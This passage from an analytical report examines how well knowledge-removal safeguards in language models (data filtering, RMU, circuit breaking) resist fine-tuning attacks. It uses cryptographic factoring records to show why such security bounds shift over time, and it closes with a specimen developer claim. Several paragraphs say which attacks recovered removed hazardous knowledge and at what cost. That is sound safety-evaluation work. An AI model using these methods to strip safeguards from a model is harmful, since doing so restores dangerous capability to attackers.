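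Maiwald and colleagues later estimated that one such run takes about 10 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, and costs about 50 dollars. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars. Their conclusion assumes that the run restored the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an attack that the models withstood, and it was the longest they tried. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, full recovery by the same method would cost more than 50 dollars.

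As Maiwald and colleagues point out, the figure assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think that data may be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars, about 4,000 times the price of the computation, and they cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Documents about a real weapon might be harder to get, but an attacker might need far fewer of them. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the attack.

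How much an attacker's choice of fine-tuning data matters also depends on the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's internal signals on hazardous topics. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid circuit breaking, so an attacker needed no special data. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models. But no safeguard they tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model on biothreat documents and also put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. An attacker with that passage already has the fact, so the model only helps them use it.

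Rathi and Radford tested filtering on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that it slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models. In the largest model, removing whole documents slowed learning about 30-fold, while removing tokens slowed it 7,000-fold.

An attacker can avoid the 7,000-fold increase, however, by fine-tuning the finished model on the missing medical text. When Rathi and Radford did this to their largest models, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU to match an unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

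They also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models. These results give little basis for predicting how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the knowledge in a model hundreds of times larger.

### Why the bound moves

If a developer states the budget in dollars, the claim gets harder to satisfy as computing gets cheaper. If prices halve every two years, the same sum buys 32 times as many steps after ten years, and a claim that was true at first may become false. Stating the budget in steps avoids this, but the same number of steps will then represent an adversary with less and less money.

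Bounded absence covers every program within the budget, so a newly discovered attack within that budget shows that the claim was false from the start. After testing, a developer can honestly report at most that no method known as of a stated date succeeds.

Factoring shows how quickly known methods can change. In the secret-prime example, the model stores a public number of about 600 digits, roughly the length of the 2,048-bit keys in common use. Researchers track progress with the RSA numbers, a published list of products of two secret primes. Factoring the 250-digit number on the list took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core) on tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

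That record stood until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260. The number has 862 bits, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored* (2026). A member of the team behind the 2020 record told Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that he would expect factoring RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250.

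Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can multiply them to check the result. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. The run took ten days and about 30 chip-years, which works out to around 1,100 chips running at once.

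Algorithms have improved too. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them.

The secret prime remains safe for now. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges 2,048-bit numbers to be still out of reach for ordinary, non-quantum computers. The method that factored RSA-250 takes time roughly proportional to

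exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. The time grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of N, yet long numbers remain impractical to factor. A problem can therefore still be impractical to solve even when an algorithm solves it in less than exponential time. Such an algorithm also doesn't rule out one-way functions, which cryptography relies on, because they only have to resist programs that run in polynomial time.

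No comparable formula exists for extracting facts from a language model. Researchers have also studied such attacks for only a few years, so there is less reason to trust that the best known method is close to the best possible.

Cryptographers keep up with changing bounds by repeatedly attacking their own systems. In SciTechDaily's account of the RSA-250 record, the computer scientist Nadia Heninger says that regular records are needed to update recommended key sizes. AI developers could also repeat their attacks on a schedule. If an attack that takes little computation appears, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw the model or add safeguards, but a developer who has published the weights can do neither. A claim about published weights therefore has to hold for as long as the target stays dangerous.

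### Models that pass separately and fail together

Suppose one model contains the first fact of the exclusive-or example and another contains the second. Each model passes with a success margin of zero, even against an adversary with unlimited computation, but someone with both models can always get the target right.

The leaks of two models can sometimes be added up. If their weights, W₁ and W₂, are independent once the answer is known, then

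I(W₁,W₂;Y) ≤ I(W₁;Y) + I(W₂;Y).

The exclusive-or facts violate this condition, because anyone who knows the answer can work out one fact from the other. Models trained on overlapping collections of web pages usually violate it too, because they share much more than the answer.

Even when the condition holds, two models that each pass a limit on an adversary's success can fail it together. If each model holds a different half of the hundred clues, an adversary with one model is right about 76% of the time, and an adversary with both is right about 84%. Each model would then pass a limit of 80%, but the two together would fail it.

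One remedy is to treat every model already public as part of the adversary's auxiliary knowledge. In the exclusive-or case, the first model released would pass, and the second would then fail with an uplift of 50 percentage points. This puts the whole burden on the second developer, who may have no way of knowing which facts the first model contains. A claim about the first model can also stop being useful when someone else releases the second.

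### A specimen statement

An imaginary developer of a 7-billion-parameter model with public weights might defend a statement like this one:

> We trained Model M from scratch on a corpus from which we removed 3,000 papers on virus transmission. As of December 1, 2026, we know of no method that uses its weights to improve accuracy on our 2,000 four-option test questions about those papers by 5 percentage points or more. This covers adversaries who can use up to 10²⁰ operations. They may have the rest of the scientific literature, 2,000 similar questions with answers, and any public model released before 2024, but not the removed papers. We tried prompting with examples, altering the hidden states, fine-tuning on permitted biology papers, and fine-tuning on the similar questions. The best of these attacks answered 28.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.0% for the best attack we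 found without Model M.

The parts of this statement have very different support:

| Part | Status | Basis or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The weights add no information about the answers to what the retained corpus contains | Proved | Training used only that corpus and random choices that the answers did not influence |
| The best attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time with the model and 27.0% without it | Measured | The uplift is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.2 |
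| No untried method within the budget does much better | Assumed | Four attacks failed |
| Adversaries do not have the removed papers | Assumed | Nobody leaks or republishes them |
| No later model supplies missing pieces | Assumed | The baseline includes only models released before 2024 |
| The test questions represent the hazard | Assumed | Experts chose them |

The proof fails if the developer used the test answers to choose which trained model to release. An outside auditor could prevent this by keeping the answers secret until the developer has chosen.

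The budget is about eight times the computation in the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues. At the price Maiwald and colleagues used, it costs about 400 dollars, so the statement gives no assurance about an adversary who spends 4,000. The developer could name a larger budget, but would then have to run more expensive attacks to get much evidence about it.

If someone finds an attack in 2027 that reaches 60% within the budget, the statement still accurately describes what the developer knew in December 2026. But the assumption about untried methods was wrong when the developer made it, and everyone who downloaded the weights can use the attack.
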